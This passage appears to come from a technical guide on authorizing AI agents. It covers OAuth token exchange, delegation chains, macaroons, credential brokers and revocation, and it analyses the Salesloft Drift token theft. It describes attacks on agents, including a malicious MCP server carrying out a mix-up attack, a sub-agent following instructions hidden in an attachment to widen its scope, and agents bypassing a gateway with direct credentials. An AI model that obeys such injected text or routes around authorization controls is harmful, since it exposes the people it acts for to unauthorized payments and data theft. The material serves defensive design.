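
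### The mix-up attack

Step 6 protects a client that uses several authorization servers, one of which may be hostile. Suppose an engineer connects the coding assistant to a malicious MCP server that offers free log analysis. The MCP server's metadata names an authorization server that the attacker runs.

1. The coding assistant records the attacker's server as the issuer and opens the engineer's browser there.
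2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the company's real sign-on service. It supplies the coding assistant's client ID, the same PKCE challenge, and the refund gateway as the resource.
3. The engineer sees the familiar company page and approves. The sign-on service sends a genuine code back to the coding assistant.
4. The coding assistant believes the code came from the attacker's server, so it sends the code and the PKCE verifier there.
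5. If the client has no secret or key of its own, the attacker can redeem both at the sign-on service and receive a token for the company's gateway.

PKCE does not help, because the client itself sends the attacker the verifier. If the client ID is the public URL of a metadata document, it is the same at every authorization server, so the attacker can easily find it too.

With issuer validation, the coding assistant compares the issuer identifier in the step 3 response, which is the company's, with the one it recorded, which is the attacker's. The two don't match, so the assistant stops the exchange before sending the code. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, the July 2026 revision newly requires clients to make this comparison whenever `iss` is present.

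The requirement has a gap when `iss` is absent, because the client then uses the recorded server's metadata to decide whether to reject the response. In this attack, the recorded server belongs to the attacker, who will state in the metadata that it never sends `iss`, so the client proceeds. The defence therefore works only if the honest sign-on service includes the field. The current revision recommends this, and a future one is expected to require it. The company should check that its own service already includes `iss`.

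### Token exchange

The clerk's token covers the accounts assistant, but the assistant may pass part of the work to sub-agents, which need tokens of their own. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another. The assistant sends the sign-on service a subject token, which represents the clerk, and an actor token, which proves its own identity. It also specifies the audience and scope it wants. The service might return a token with these contents, which it signs:

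```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-27",
  "act": {"sub": "accounts-assistant"},
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "scope": "invoices:read refunds:write",
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the clerk, whose authority the request uses, and the actor (`act`) is the assistant that uses it. Only the gateway should accept the token, and only until it expires (`exp`) at 10:05 UTC on 7 October 2026.

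The standard also allows impersonation, in which the exchange returns a token that doesn't identify an actor. A buyer whose vendor advertises "token exchange" should therefore ask for a sample token and check it for the `act` field.

Now suppose the assistant starts an invoice checker to compare the two charges, and the checker starts a document reader to extract text from the customer's attachment. Neither needs to issue refunds. If every exchange goes well, the tokens look like this:

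| Holder | Subject | Actors, latest first | Scope | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts assistant | clerk-27 | accounts-assistant | `invoices:read refunds:write` | 10:05 |
| Invoice checker | clerk-27 | invoice-checker, accounts-assistant | `invoices:read` | 10:03 |
| Document reader | clerk-27 | document-reader, invoice-checker, accounts-assistant | `invoices:read` | 10:02 |

### Where the chain flattens or widens

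The delegation chain becomes incomplete when a step drops some of the names. RFC 8693 lets the service nest earlier actors inside the `act` field but does not require it. If the service records only the latest actor, the gateway's log shows that the document reader acted for clerk 27, but not which agent started the request. If the checker instead gives the reader a credential that names only the software, the clerk's identity is lost too. Surapani and colleagues describe the result as an action that is authenticated but detached from the original authorization.

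A later agent in the chain can receive more authority than the one before it. For example, the document reader might follow an instruction in the attachment and request a token with `refunds:write`. The clerk has that right, so if the sign-on service compares the request only with the clerk's rights, it will issue the token, even though the checker that started the reader could not issue refunds. The service should also compare the requested scope with the scope of the token it received, and refuse anything extra.

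Tallam argues that token exchange does not natively represent the chain and does not enforce narrowing. The first criticism is too strong for the standard, RFC 8693, which supports nested actors, but it fits deployments that leave them out. The second is fair, because RFC 8693 leaves scope to the issuer's policy. The standard also requires recipients to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The gateway therefore cannot rely on the list of actors to restrict the document reader, and the issuer must already have narrowed the scope.

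Surapani and colleagues give an example that involves no token exchange. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service accepts the call.

### Authority drift and composite principals

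Flattening and widening are both forms of what Surapani and colleagues call authority drift, in which the permission that reaches a tool is broader, harder to attribute or less limited in time than the permission granted at the start of the task. Even with a fresh token, a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, for instance because the clerk has since changed the instruction. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a gateway consider the token's expiry time, how long the task has run, when the user approved it, how many calls it has made and when anyone last checked the policy.

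Tallam's remedy is to make the whole chain the principal. A composite principal is an ordered list

Π = ⟨π₀, π₁, …, πₙ⟩

in which π₀ is the person who started the work and πₙ is the agent that is about to act. Each entry records an identity, the set of capabilities Kᵢ it held when it delegated, the time of the delegation and how long it lasts. Every delegation must satisfy Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ, so no agent can receive a capability that its predecessor lacked. The effective authority is the intersection of all the sets after expired capabilities have dropped out:

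K*(Π) = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

If every step obeyed the subset rule and nothing has expired, this intersection is Kₙ, the last set. The intersection matters when something has gone wrong earlier. Suppose the sign-on service mistakenly gives the document reader the right to issue refunds. The clerk's and assistant's sets contain that right, but the checker's does not, so it is outside K* and the gateway refuses the refund.

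The intersection also closes a loophole in the time limits. Tallam requires a delegation to last no longer than the one before it, but compares their durations, not their end times. An assistant with five minutes of authority from 10:00 could delegate for another five minutes at 10:04, which would let the sub-agent continue until 10:09. With the intersection, the sub-agent loses its authority at 10:05, because the assistant's capabilities expire then, which empties both the assistant's set and the intersection.

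Each entry records the rights the delegator held at the moment of delegation and, by design, does not reflect later changes. If a manager withdraws the clerk's refund rights at 10:01, the recorded set still contains them. The gateway should therefore also check the clerk's current rights, or keep delegations short enough that the delay before a withdrawal takes effect is tolerable.

Tallam reports that a reference implementation enforced attenuation correctly in every trial and made its decisions in less than ten microseconds. This speed is unsurprising, since the calculation is only a few set intersections. Tallam argues for the model's guarantees without formally proving them, and leaves a test with live agents to later work. In practice, obtaining an accurate Kᵢ from every participant is harder than the calculation, particularly if some participants belong to other companies.

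### A delegation that the user signs

In token exchange, the sign-on service vouches for the delegation. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that the user sign the delegation instead. They want any outside service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using.

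The design uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token that a sign-on service issues when a person logs in. The second, the agent-ID token, describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations. The third is a new delegation token, which the user signs. It contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, along with the permitted scope, an expiry time and possibly an address for checking revocation. A service that receives all three checks the signatures, confirms that the references match, and then compares the request with the scope.

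The clerk would sign a statement that lets the accounts assistant refund up to 140 dollars on invoice 4471 before 10:05. The hashes prevent another agent from attaching the statement to its own identity. A dishonest administrator at the sign-on service would need the clerk's signing key to forge the clerk's consent, whereas an administrator who controls token exchange would not.

It also helps if the token describes the agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal is built for users who can watch a video assessment, but the agent reads only text, so its diagnosis omits the video evidence. A token that described this limitation would let the portal request human review.

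Under the proposal, a language model would set the scope by translating the user's instruction into structured rules about specific resources, which the user would then review. South and colleagues consider natural language too ambiguous to be enforced as policy by itself. They leave the accuracy of the translation and the checks on it to future work.

User signatures are harder to deploy because the clerk needs a signing key and software that accurately shows what the key is about to sign. If the assistant's own runtime draws the approval page, a compromised runtime could display 140 dollars and get a signature for 190. The company could put the approval page in a separate application, but this adds cost for every clerk. Token exchange is simpler for a gateway inside one company, where everyone already trusts the sign-on service. User signatures make more sense when the receiving service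 belongs to someone else and may later need to prove that the customer agreed.

South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, a standard for signed claims that the holder can present without contacting the issuer each time. These credentials can reveal only the facts a service needs, but they lack OpenID Connect's mature support for token refresh and revocation. The researchers therefore favour combining the two, so that an OpenID Connect token can contain a verifiable credential.

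### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

An attenuated token is one whose permissions a holder has narrowed before passing it on. Macaroons, the best-known design, let the holder do this without contacting the issuer. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a code computed with HMAC over the identifier and caveats.

Suppose the gateway keeps a secret key k and gives the accounts assistant a macaroon for grant 88, restricted to invoice 4471. The gateway calculates:

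s₀ = HMAC(k, "grant 88")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "invoice = 4471")

The assistant receives the two pieces of text and s₁, but not k or s₀. To give the invoice checker permission only to read, it adds a caveat and uses s₁ as the key for the next code:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "tool = read_invoice, before 10:03")

It then sends the checker the three pieces of text and s₂, and keeps s₁ to itself. When the checker makes a request, the gateway starts from k, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with s₂. It also confirms that the request satisfies both caveats. If the checker deletes the last caveat to regain the right to issue refunds, it needs s₁, the value that matches the shorter list, and it cannot calculate s₁ from s₂. The checker can still add caveats, such as an earlier deadline for the document reader.

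Surapani and colleagues point out that the verifier must understand a macaroon's caveats. A gateway that doesn't understand "tool = read_invoice" has to refuse the request, because ignoring the caveat would restore the authority that it removed. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token. Checking its code requires k, so the payment service would need k to verify the macaroon, and could then use it to create new ones. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures to avoid sharing a secret key.

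The alternative is to ask a central issuer for each new token, as in token exchange. The two methods fail differently:

| Question | Holder narrows the token offline | Central issuer creates each token |
|---|---|---|
| Can a sub-agent gain authority? | No, if the gateway enforces every caveat | Yes, if the issuer's policy has a mistake |
| Does delegation continue during an outage at the issuer? | Yes | No |
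| Does the company know who received authority? | Only when someone uses the token | Yes, at the time of issue |
| Can policy refuse the delegation itself? | No | Yes |
| Can the operator revoke one sub-agent's token? | Only if it has its own identifier that the gateway checks | Yes, if the gateway checks for revocation |

The third row shows the main weakness of offline narrowing for an audit. The assistant could add the caveat "actor = invoice-checker", but that text does not prove who holds the token. The gateway must authenticate the checker separately and compare that identity with the caveat.

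Central issuing puts more load on the sign-on service. If the company's 6,000 live sub-agents each need a new token every five minutes, the service must handle 20 exchanges a second. Ordinary servers can manage that rate, but every agent then depends on them.

Surapani and colleagues suggest treating different levels of risk differently, and the refund gateway could do the same. A sub-agent could read invoices with a token that its parent narrowed offline. For a refund to the original card, the gateway would use a token from the central issuer to check both the clerk and the agent when the call arrives. A refund to a new bank account would go back to the clerk for approval.

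Neither method determines the right scope. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which uses the meaning of a task to select a scope and then attenuates macaroons to enforce it. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening the grant, but if the selected scope is too broad, every token in the chain may be too broad as well.

### When the company approves the connection

In the MCP flow described above, each clerk approves the adapter's connection. This becomes tedious if the accounts assistant also uses services outside the company, such as a supplier's invoice archive with its own authorization server. It also leaves the company with little control over which services its staff connect.

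With enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to MCP, an administrator approves the connection once at the company's identity provider, the sign-on service that holds its staff accounts. The extension uses the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which @IT lists among the mechanisms that NIST discusses for companies. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens. The clerk's connection to the archive then works like this:

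1. The clerk signs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider, and the adapter receives a signed statement of the clerk's identity.
2. The adapter exchanges this statement for an assertion addressed to the archive's authorization server. Before issuing it, the identity provider checks whether company policy allows this clerk to use the archive through this assistant.
3. The adapter presents the assertion to the archive's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an access token.
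4. The adapter uses the access token at the archive.

The clerk sees no consent page for the archive. The supplier must agree in advance to trust the company's identity provider, so the method suits established business relationships better than newly discovered servers.

The administrator approved a connection and its scopes without knowing about invoice 4471, so the gateway still needs evidence of what the clerk asked for. If the company later disables the clerk's account, the identity provider stops issuing assertions, but the archive may keep accepting the existing access token until it expires.

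### Absent users and shared assistants

Suppose the customer's bank will confirm the duplicate charge overnight, but the clerk goes home at five. South and colleagues note that one of OAuth's original requirements was to let access continue while the user is offline, usually through a refresh token. In MCP, a client may request the scope `offline_access` if the authorization server supports it, but must not assume that it will receive a refresh token. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token regularly, which limits how long a stolen one stays useful.

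A refresh token can let the assistant keep its authority long after the refund is finished. Tallam forbids open-ended delegation and has a controller renew the authority at intervals, with a log entry for each renewal. At each renewal, the company can check that the task is still open and that the clerk still works there. If the clerk has resigned, the renewal should fail and a manager should issue a new grant, because otherwise the log would attribute later refunds to someone who has left.

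Zhou and Zhang observe that a sub-agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, and that a cached result can remain available after the agent loses access to its source. An operator who stops renewal therefore also needs to cancel running sub-agents and queued actions, and delete stored copies of invoices that the assistant is no longer allowed to read.

Suppose a northern clerk and a southern clerk share an accounts assistant in a team chat. If the runtime holds both clerks' tokens, it might use the southern clerk's token to answer the northern clerk's question. Each call should use only the authority of the person who requested it, and the gateway should refuse a call if the runtime cannot establish who that was. The runtime also has to separate the clerks' data, because a southern invoice already in the model's context could appear in an answer to the northern clerk without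 another call to the gateway.

Revocation has to distinguish the users as well. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which represents delegations as a graph and revokes individual links. A shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent path of authorization remains valid. When the northern clerk leaves, the assistant can keep working for the southern clerk. For this to be safe, the gateway must remove any permission that came only through the northern clerk.

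### The state of the standards

The ordinary delegation parts of these designs are mature. RFC 8693 and the standards for the resource parameter and issuer validation are published, and libraries can implement them. The texts about agents are newer. In its response to a NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the fine-grained results people expect from agent identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

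The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, known as AIMS, treats agents as workloads with delegated authority. Surapani and colleagues report that it also stresses preserving the user's context for authorization and audit. Transaction Tokens carry authorization details along a chain of internal calls. They and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant both began as drafts in the IETF's OAuth working group. Drafts can change, so a company that builds on one should record which version it used.

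NIST began by asking, in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how companies might identify agents and which standards need to change. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it also asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Its ten tenets call for each agent to have an identity distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. NIST (2026) has also completed more general guidelines on protecting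 identity and access tokens.

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| RFC 8693, token exchange | Published IETF standard |
| OAuth 2.1, on which MCP authorization builds | Draft, as cited in the July 2026 revision of MCP |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (AIMS) | IETF draft |
| NIST concept paper, February 2026 | Initial public draft, with more than 600 responses |
| NIST token guidelines, September 2026 | Final |
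| NIST design tenets, October 2026 | Blog post that will guide NIST's demonstrations |
| NIST practice guide in the SP 1800 series | Planned |

A vendor therefore cannot yet claim compliance with a finished NIST standard for agent identity. But it can show a buyer a token for a test refund, which lists the clerk, assistant, audience, scope and expiry time, and the log entry the gateway wrote when the token arrived.

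## Holding, issuing and revoking tool credentials

The clerk's token works at the gateway but not at the payment service. To issue the refund, some component must present a second credential that the payment service accepts, and that component should not be the adapter.

Suppose the company gives the adapter the payment key and programs it to check with the gateway before each refund. An attacker who takes over the adapter can skip that check and send a 900-dollar refund straight to the payment service, which accepts the valid key. If the adapter holds only its gateway credential, the attacker has to send every refund through the gateway and stay within the gateway's limits.

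Having two credentials also makes it easier to recover from a compromise. The operator can revoke one adapter instance at the gateway without replacing the payment key, or replace the payment key without changing any of the 150 instances.

### Three places to keep the payment key

The easiest place to keep a tool credential is the agent's own environment, as a variable or a line in a configuration file. Programs that the agent starts can usually read it there, including a shell command that the model runs because of hostile text. Attackers look for such variables. Vercel (2026), a cloud hosting company, traces an intrusion in April 2026 to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved into Vercel's systems and decrypted environment variables classed as non-sensitive. According to The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai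 believes the attacker entered the Workspace with a compromised OAuth token.

A vault is a service that stores secrets and releases them to authenticated programs. The runtime fetches the payment key from the vault when needed, so the key stays out of code and container images, and the operator can replace it in one place. But once the runtime has the key, an attacker who controls the runtime can copy the key from memory or fetch it again.

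A broker keeps the key and makes the call itself. For example, the runtime sends the broker a request to refund 140 dollars on invoice 4471 and receives only the result. Zhou and Zhang describe two designs of this kind. MiniScope, which also selects scopes, routes an agent's requests through a proxy so that the agent never sees a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials checks the approval and carries out that operation.

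| Place | What an attacker in the runtime gets | What the company can log | Replacing the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's environment | The key, usable anywhere until someone replaces it | Only what the payment service records | Update every instance |
| Vault that the runtime can read | The key, though it may expire soon | Each retrieval, but not each use | Update the vault |
| Broker that makes the call | No key, but the ability to request permitted calls | Each call and its arguments | Update the broker |

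The broker is the best choice for refunds, but if it holds long-lived keys for every tool, an attacker who breaks into it gets them all. The broker can reduce this risk by obtaining a short-lived credential for each call, where the tool allows it.

### The Sovereign Execution Broker

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a broker that does this for agents that change cloud infrastructure. Their example is a firewall change, which the coding assistant might request when engineers launch a new service:

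1. The assistant proposes opening port 443 to a range of internal addresses. It holds no credential that can change the firewall.
2. An admission service checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate. The certificate lists the operation, the firewall and the exact parameters. It also records the evidence used for the decision, a validity period, the policy version, a revocation number and a nonce.
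3. The assistant sends the certificate to the broker with its request. The broker runs the checks in the table below and reserves the nonce in a database, so that nobody can use the certificate twice.
4. The broker asks AWS, Amazon's cloud service, for a temporary session. A policy attached to the session allows only one operation, on that one firewall.
5. The broker sends the call through its own proxy, which compares the port and address range with the certificate just before forwarding it.
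6. The broker signs a record of the outcome, with the start and end times, the result and, if available, a hash of the firewall's new state.

| Check | A request that fails it |
|---|---|
| Signature | The assistant wrote the certificate itself |
| Match | The certificate says port 443 and the request says port 22 |
| Time | The certificate has expired |
| Policy version | The company has changed its firewall rules since the approval |
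| Revocation | An operator has cancelled outstanding certificates |
| Current state | Someone has shut down the network that the firewall protects |
| Replay | Another request has already used the certificate |
| Enforceability | Neither AWS nor the broker can restrict the port |

If a check fails, the broker makes no call and signs a record of which check failed.

The proxy in step 5 is necessary because cloud permission languages can usually restrict the operation and the resource, but not every parameter. The payment service needs the same kind of proxy because it accepts one general company credential for any refund.

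The shortest session AWS issues for this purpose lasts 15 minutes, although the call takes a fraction of a second. A thief who obtained the session could use it on that firewall for the rest of that time. Revocation would not stop this, because the broker checks for it only before requesting the session. If the thief could also use the session to call AWS directly, the proxy's limit on the port would not apply. To prevent this, the operator can have AWS accept changes only through the company's own network endpoint, a condition that He and Yu include among their controls.

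He and Yu report using Kubernetes tokens that last 60 seconds. Standard Kubernetes rejects requests for tokens that last less than ten minutes, so an operator should check the actual lifetime before relying on the 60-second figure.

### What the prototype achieved

He and Yu wrote the broker in about 4,200 lines of Go and ran three copies of it on AWS. They timed 5,000 trials of each configuration against live AWS and Kubernetes services. The table gives the median delays in milliseconds.

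| Step | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Verify and match the certificate | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Reserve the nonce | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Query the current state | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Obtain the short-lived credential | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Write the log | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total added by the broker | 28.20 | 136.90 |
| Direct call without a broker | 12.50 | 85.00 |

The paper's text also gives 105.2 milliseconds for obtaining the AWS credential, but only 46.7 milliseconds is consistent with the total. Either way, a clerk would not notice the delay on a refund. Request volume is a tighter constraint. The broker handled up to 820 requests a second for Kubernetes, but only 240 a second for AWS before Amazon began refusing credential requests.

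For the security tests, He and Yu ran 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, such as replayed certificates, altered parameters and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker blocked all 9,000. They also crashed the broker 50 times. In the 25 crashes before a call, no change took place. In the other 25, the broker used a unique request number to check with the cloud service whether the change had happened. It recorded every outcome correctly and did not repeat any changes.

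He and Yu chose the faults themselves and simulated the network and database failures, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the broker would stop an attacker looking for a way around it.

The check on current state can also be too strict. When the check allowed no changes, the broker refused requests even if someone had edited only a description or a label. In a simulation with other work going on, the broker refused 4.2% of requests for this reason, and each would have needed a new approval.

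### Token passthrough and the upstream token

A developer who doesn't want to manage a payment credential might have the adapter obtain a token for the payment service and the gateway forward it unchanged. The Model Context Protocol calls this token passthrough and forbids it, because an MCP server must not accept a token that was not issued for it.

Refunds would go through with this arrangement, but it causes several problems:

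- The adapter can send its payment token directly to the payment service and avoid the gateway's limits.
- The gateway may be unable to read the token, so it cannot tell which adapter is calling.
- The payment service's log may attribute the refund to the wrong program, because the gateway sent the request with somebody else's token.
- A thief with a stolen payment token can use the gateway as a relay.
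- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it at the others.

According to the protocol's guidance, a server that starts as a simple relay may need security controls later, which are easier to add if the tokens are separate from the start.

The alternative is to use one token for each connection:

| | Adapter to gateway | Gateway to payment service |
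|---|---|---|
| Held by | The adapter | The gateway |
| Client named in the token | The accounts assistant | The gateway |
| Accepted only by | The gateway | The payment service |

How the gateway obtains the second token, called the upstream token, depends on the payment service. If the payment service trusts the company's sign-on service, the gateway can use token exchange and keep the clerk's name in the new token. If the payment provider runs its own authorization server, the clerk can approve the gateway there, and the gateway stores the resulting token. Otherwise, the gateway must use its own credential. The payment service's log then shows only the gateway, so the gateway should record the payment service's refund number beside the names of the clerk and assistant.

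### How many calls a stolen token allows

A thief can make at most as many calls as the call rate multiplied by the stolen token's remaining life. At 10 calls a minute, a 60-minute bearer token allows 600 calls and a 5-minute token allows 50. If every call is a $200 refund, the shorter life cuts the maximum loss from $120,000 to $10,000. These figures assume that the thief copies the token as soon as the sign-on service issues it. A token stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average, which reduces the average number of calls to 300 and 25.

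The gateway has to enforce the adapter's usual rate of 10 calls a minute as a limit, because someone who steals the token has no reason to keep to that rate. Without a limit, a program making 10 calls a second could make 3,000 calls in the token's 5-minute lifetime.

A stolen refresh token has a much larger effect, because the thief can exchange it for new access tokens until someone revokes it. Let r be the call rate, D the time from theft to revocation and L the lifetime of an access token. If the sign-on service revokes only the refresh token, the thief can keep using the last access token until it expires, so the maximum is:

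calls = r × (D + L)

| What the thief has | What the company does | Most calls at 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute access token | Nothing before it expires | 600 |
| 5-minute access token | Nothing before it expires | 50 |
| 60-minute access token | Blocks it at the gateway after 20 minutes | 200 |
| Refresh token for 60-minute access tokens | Revokes the refresh token after 8 hours | 5,400 |
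| Refresh token for 5-minute access tokens | Revokes the refresh token after 8 hours | 4,850 |
| Refresh token for 5-minute access tokens | Also blocks the adapter at the gateway after 8 hours | 4,800 |

Shortening the access token's life from 60 minutes to 5 cuts the maximum number of calls a thief can make by 92% without a refresh token, but by only 10% with one, because almost all the calls then take place before anyone notices the theft. If the gateway updates its list of blocked adapters once an hour, the thief could make up to 600 more calls after the operator blocks the adapter. Sender-constrained tokens help in all of these cases, unless the thief also obtained the adapter's key.

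### The Salesloft Drift theft

Companies put Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites and connected it to their accounts at other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on its investigation, found that an attacker used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. The exports began by 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August.

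The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Cloudflare, one of the companies affected, found 104 of its API tokens in its stolen data. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

The breach resulted from how Salesloft held its customers' tokens. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises findings by the security firm Mandiant, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Because the tokens were genuine, the attacker did not need to deceive the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce.

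Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The theft extended beyond Salesforce. On 9 August, the attacker used tokens for the Drift Email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

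Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens, including refresh tokens, on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. At 10 calls a minute, that was long enough for 172,800 calls. But the number of calls can be a poor measure of the damage. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, reports that a single bulk export copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. A token that expired after 5 minutes would still have allowed that export, so a gateway should also limit how much data one call can return.

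The attacker also tried a stolen Drift token against the identity company Okta and failed. In *The Salesloft incident*, Okta credits a rule that its Salesforce account accept connections only from approved network addresses. The token was valid, but the attacker used it from an unapproved address. According to CyberScoop, many companies don't take this precaution because setting it up is manual, often laborious, and requires input from every vendor.

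That October, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce, and used them in the same way. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta was a customer this time too and was again unharmed.

### Rotation and revocation

Rotation replaces a credential, usually on a schedule, and revocation makes an existing one stop working. To rotate the payment key without interrupting refunds, the operator creates a second key, gives it to the broker, confirms that refunds are using it and then revokes the first. If the operator forgets to revoke the first key, a thief who copied it can keep using it.

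Rotating refresh tokens can also reveal a theft. The sign-on service issues a new refresh token with each exchange and accepts each one only once. If a thief and the adapter both hold a copy, whichever uses it second presents a token that has already been replaced. The service can then cancel every refresh token descended from the original. An active adapter with 5-minute access tokens would reveal the theft within about five minutes, but one that sits idle overnight would not reveal it until morning.

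The Drift case shows why it matters who can revoke a credential. Salesloft managed the OAuth client keys centrally, so it could replace them and invalidate all the affected tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it. An operator should therefore record where each credential comes from and who can revoke it.

Revocation is harder when agents have passed authority to one another. Suppose the accounts assistant uses the invoice checker for a clerk's refund, and an audit manager uses the same checker for a nightly review. The checker in turn uses the document reader for both jobs:

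- clerk → accounts assistant → invoice checker → document reader
- audit manager → invoice checker → document reader

Under VERA's rule for shared agents, if the operator revokes the accounts assistant, the checker and the reader lose the clerk's authority but can continue the audit. To apply this rule, the sign-on service must record which path each token came from, and the gateway must reject tokens from the path that the revocation broke. A valid path must also start from a person or service account that still has authority. Otherwise, two agents that had delegated to each other could maintain each other's access after everyone else's had ended.

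He and Yu's broker uses a simpler but less precise method. Each certificate contains the value of a company-wide counter, and an operator cancels certificates by raising the counter. The broker needs no list of cancelled certificates, but it rejects every certificate with the old value, so stopping one bad change sends all the other pending changes back for approval. In tests, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to reject all the old certificates. At 10 calls a minute, the longest delay allows about one more call.

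### The cost in availability

Fast revocation depends on services that must always be available. He and Yu's broker checks the counter every five seconds. If it loses contact with the revocation service, its stored copy expires after five seconds and the broker refuses everything until the connection returns. This prevents an attacker from cutting the broker off to keep using an old certificate, but it also means a short network fault stops every agent's changes. Changes also stop if the broker itself fails, so a company would need spare brokers in separate locations.

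Short-lived tokens have a similar drawback. Suppose the company's sign-on service is down for ten minutes and each adapter requests a new token only when its old one expires. Every adapter with 5-minute tokens loses access at some point during the outage, compared with about one in six with 60-minute tokens. Adapters could renew their tokens halfway through their lives, but those with 5-minute tokens would then be sure of only about two and a half minutes of access once an outage began.

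Revocation after a theft can cause a much longer interruption. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September 2025 and restored it on 16 September, with some integrations still to follow. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although there was no evidence of malicious activity in it. Sales staff could keep working, but records stopped synchronising between Salesloft and Salesforce, and Salesloft had to help customers reconcile them before turning the connection back on.

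A company can decide in advance which work may continue after it revokes a key. If it revoked the payment key, for example, clerks could still read invoices and prepare refunds, and the gateway would hold the refunds until the new key was in place. If refunds and new charges used separate keys, customers could keep paying while the refund key was replaced.

### Making the gateway the only route

These controls apply only to calls that go through the gateway. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, calls this requirement the strongest precondition of his design, in which agents may only propose actions. A central service checks each proposal against current policy and facts at the moment of execution. If something relevant has changed since the agent started, the service rejects the proposal and the agent must run the task again.

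Salas tested what happens when agents also have credentials that bypass the service. He ran three versions of the same workload on one computer, with proposals that he had recorded from a model:

| Arrangement | Actions in the service's own log | Actions that took place | Bypasses detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls through the service | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Eight direct calls, no outside check | 18 | 26 | 0 |
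| Eight direct calls, with an outside check | 18 | 26 | 8 |

The service's log looked complete in all three cases. Salas found the direct calls only by comparing that log with a separate record kept by the system that carried out the actions. The comparison found all eight calls within 131 milliseconds, but only after they had happened, and the test assumed that the separate record was complete. The refund company could make the same comparison with the payment service's list of refunds, which would detect a bypass but not prevent the payment.

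To prevent bypasses, Salas recommends isolating credentials, restricting outgoing connections and letting the central service control the components that call the tools. The table shows why the company needs the first two together:

| | Agent can connect to the payment service | Network blocks the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the payment key | The bypass works | It fails from this machine, but a thief can use the key elsewhere |
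| Agent holds no payment key | The payment service refuses the call | The agent has neither a key nor a route |

Credential isolation has to cover every copy of the key, including those in old configuration files and on engineers' laptops. It also has to cover the agent's built-in tools, since a runtime that keeps its own shell or web access can bypass the gateway, as Kodathala found with aiAuthZ. Restrictions on incoming connections, like the one that protected Okta, protect against the remaining risk of a stolen key by making the payment service accept it only from the gateway's address.

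Limits on outgoing requests also protect credentials that nobody knowingly gave the agent. Cloud machines can often obtain credentials from an internal address, 169.254.169.254. The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes a malicious server that sends a client to this address during sign-in. When the client follows the link, the response or an error message may expose the machine's cloud credentials to the attacker. For clients that run on servers, the guidance recommends sending these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

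Requests that only read data need the same treatment. The design by He and Yu lets agents keep credentials for reading, because its purpose is to control changes. That may be acceptable for firewall settings but not for customers' invoices, since the main harm in the Drift theft came from reading and copying records. Salas requires approval for any transfer of protected data outside the company, even if the tool is labeled read-only in its own description.

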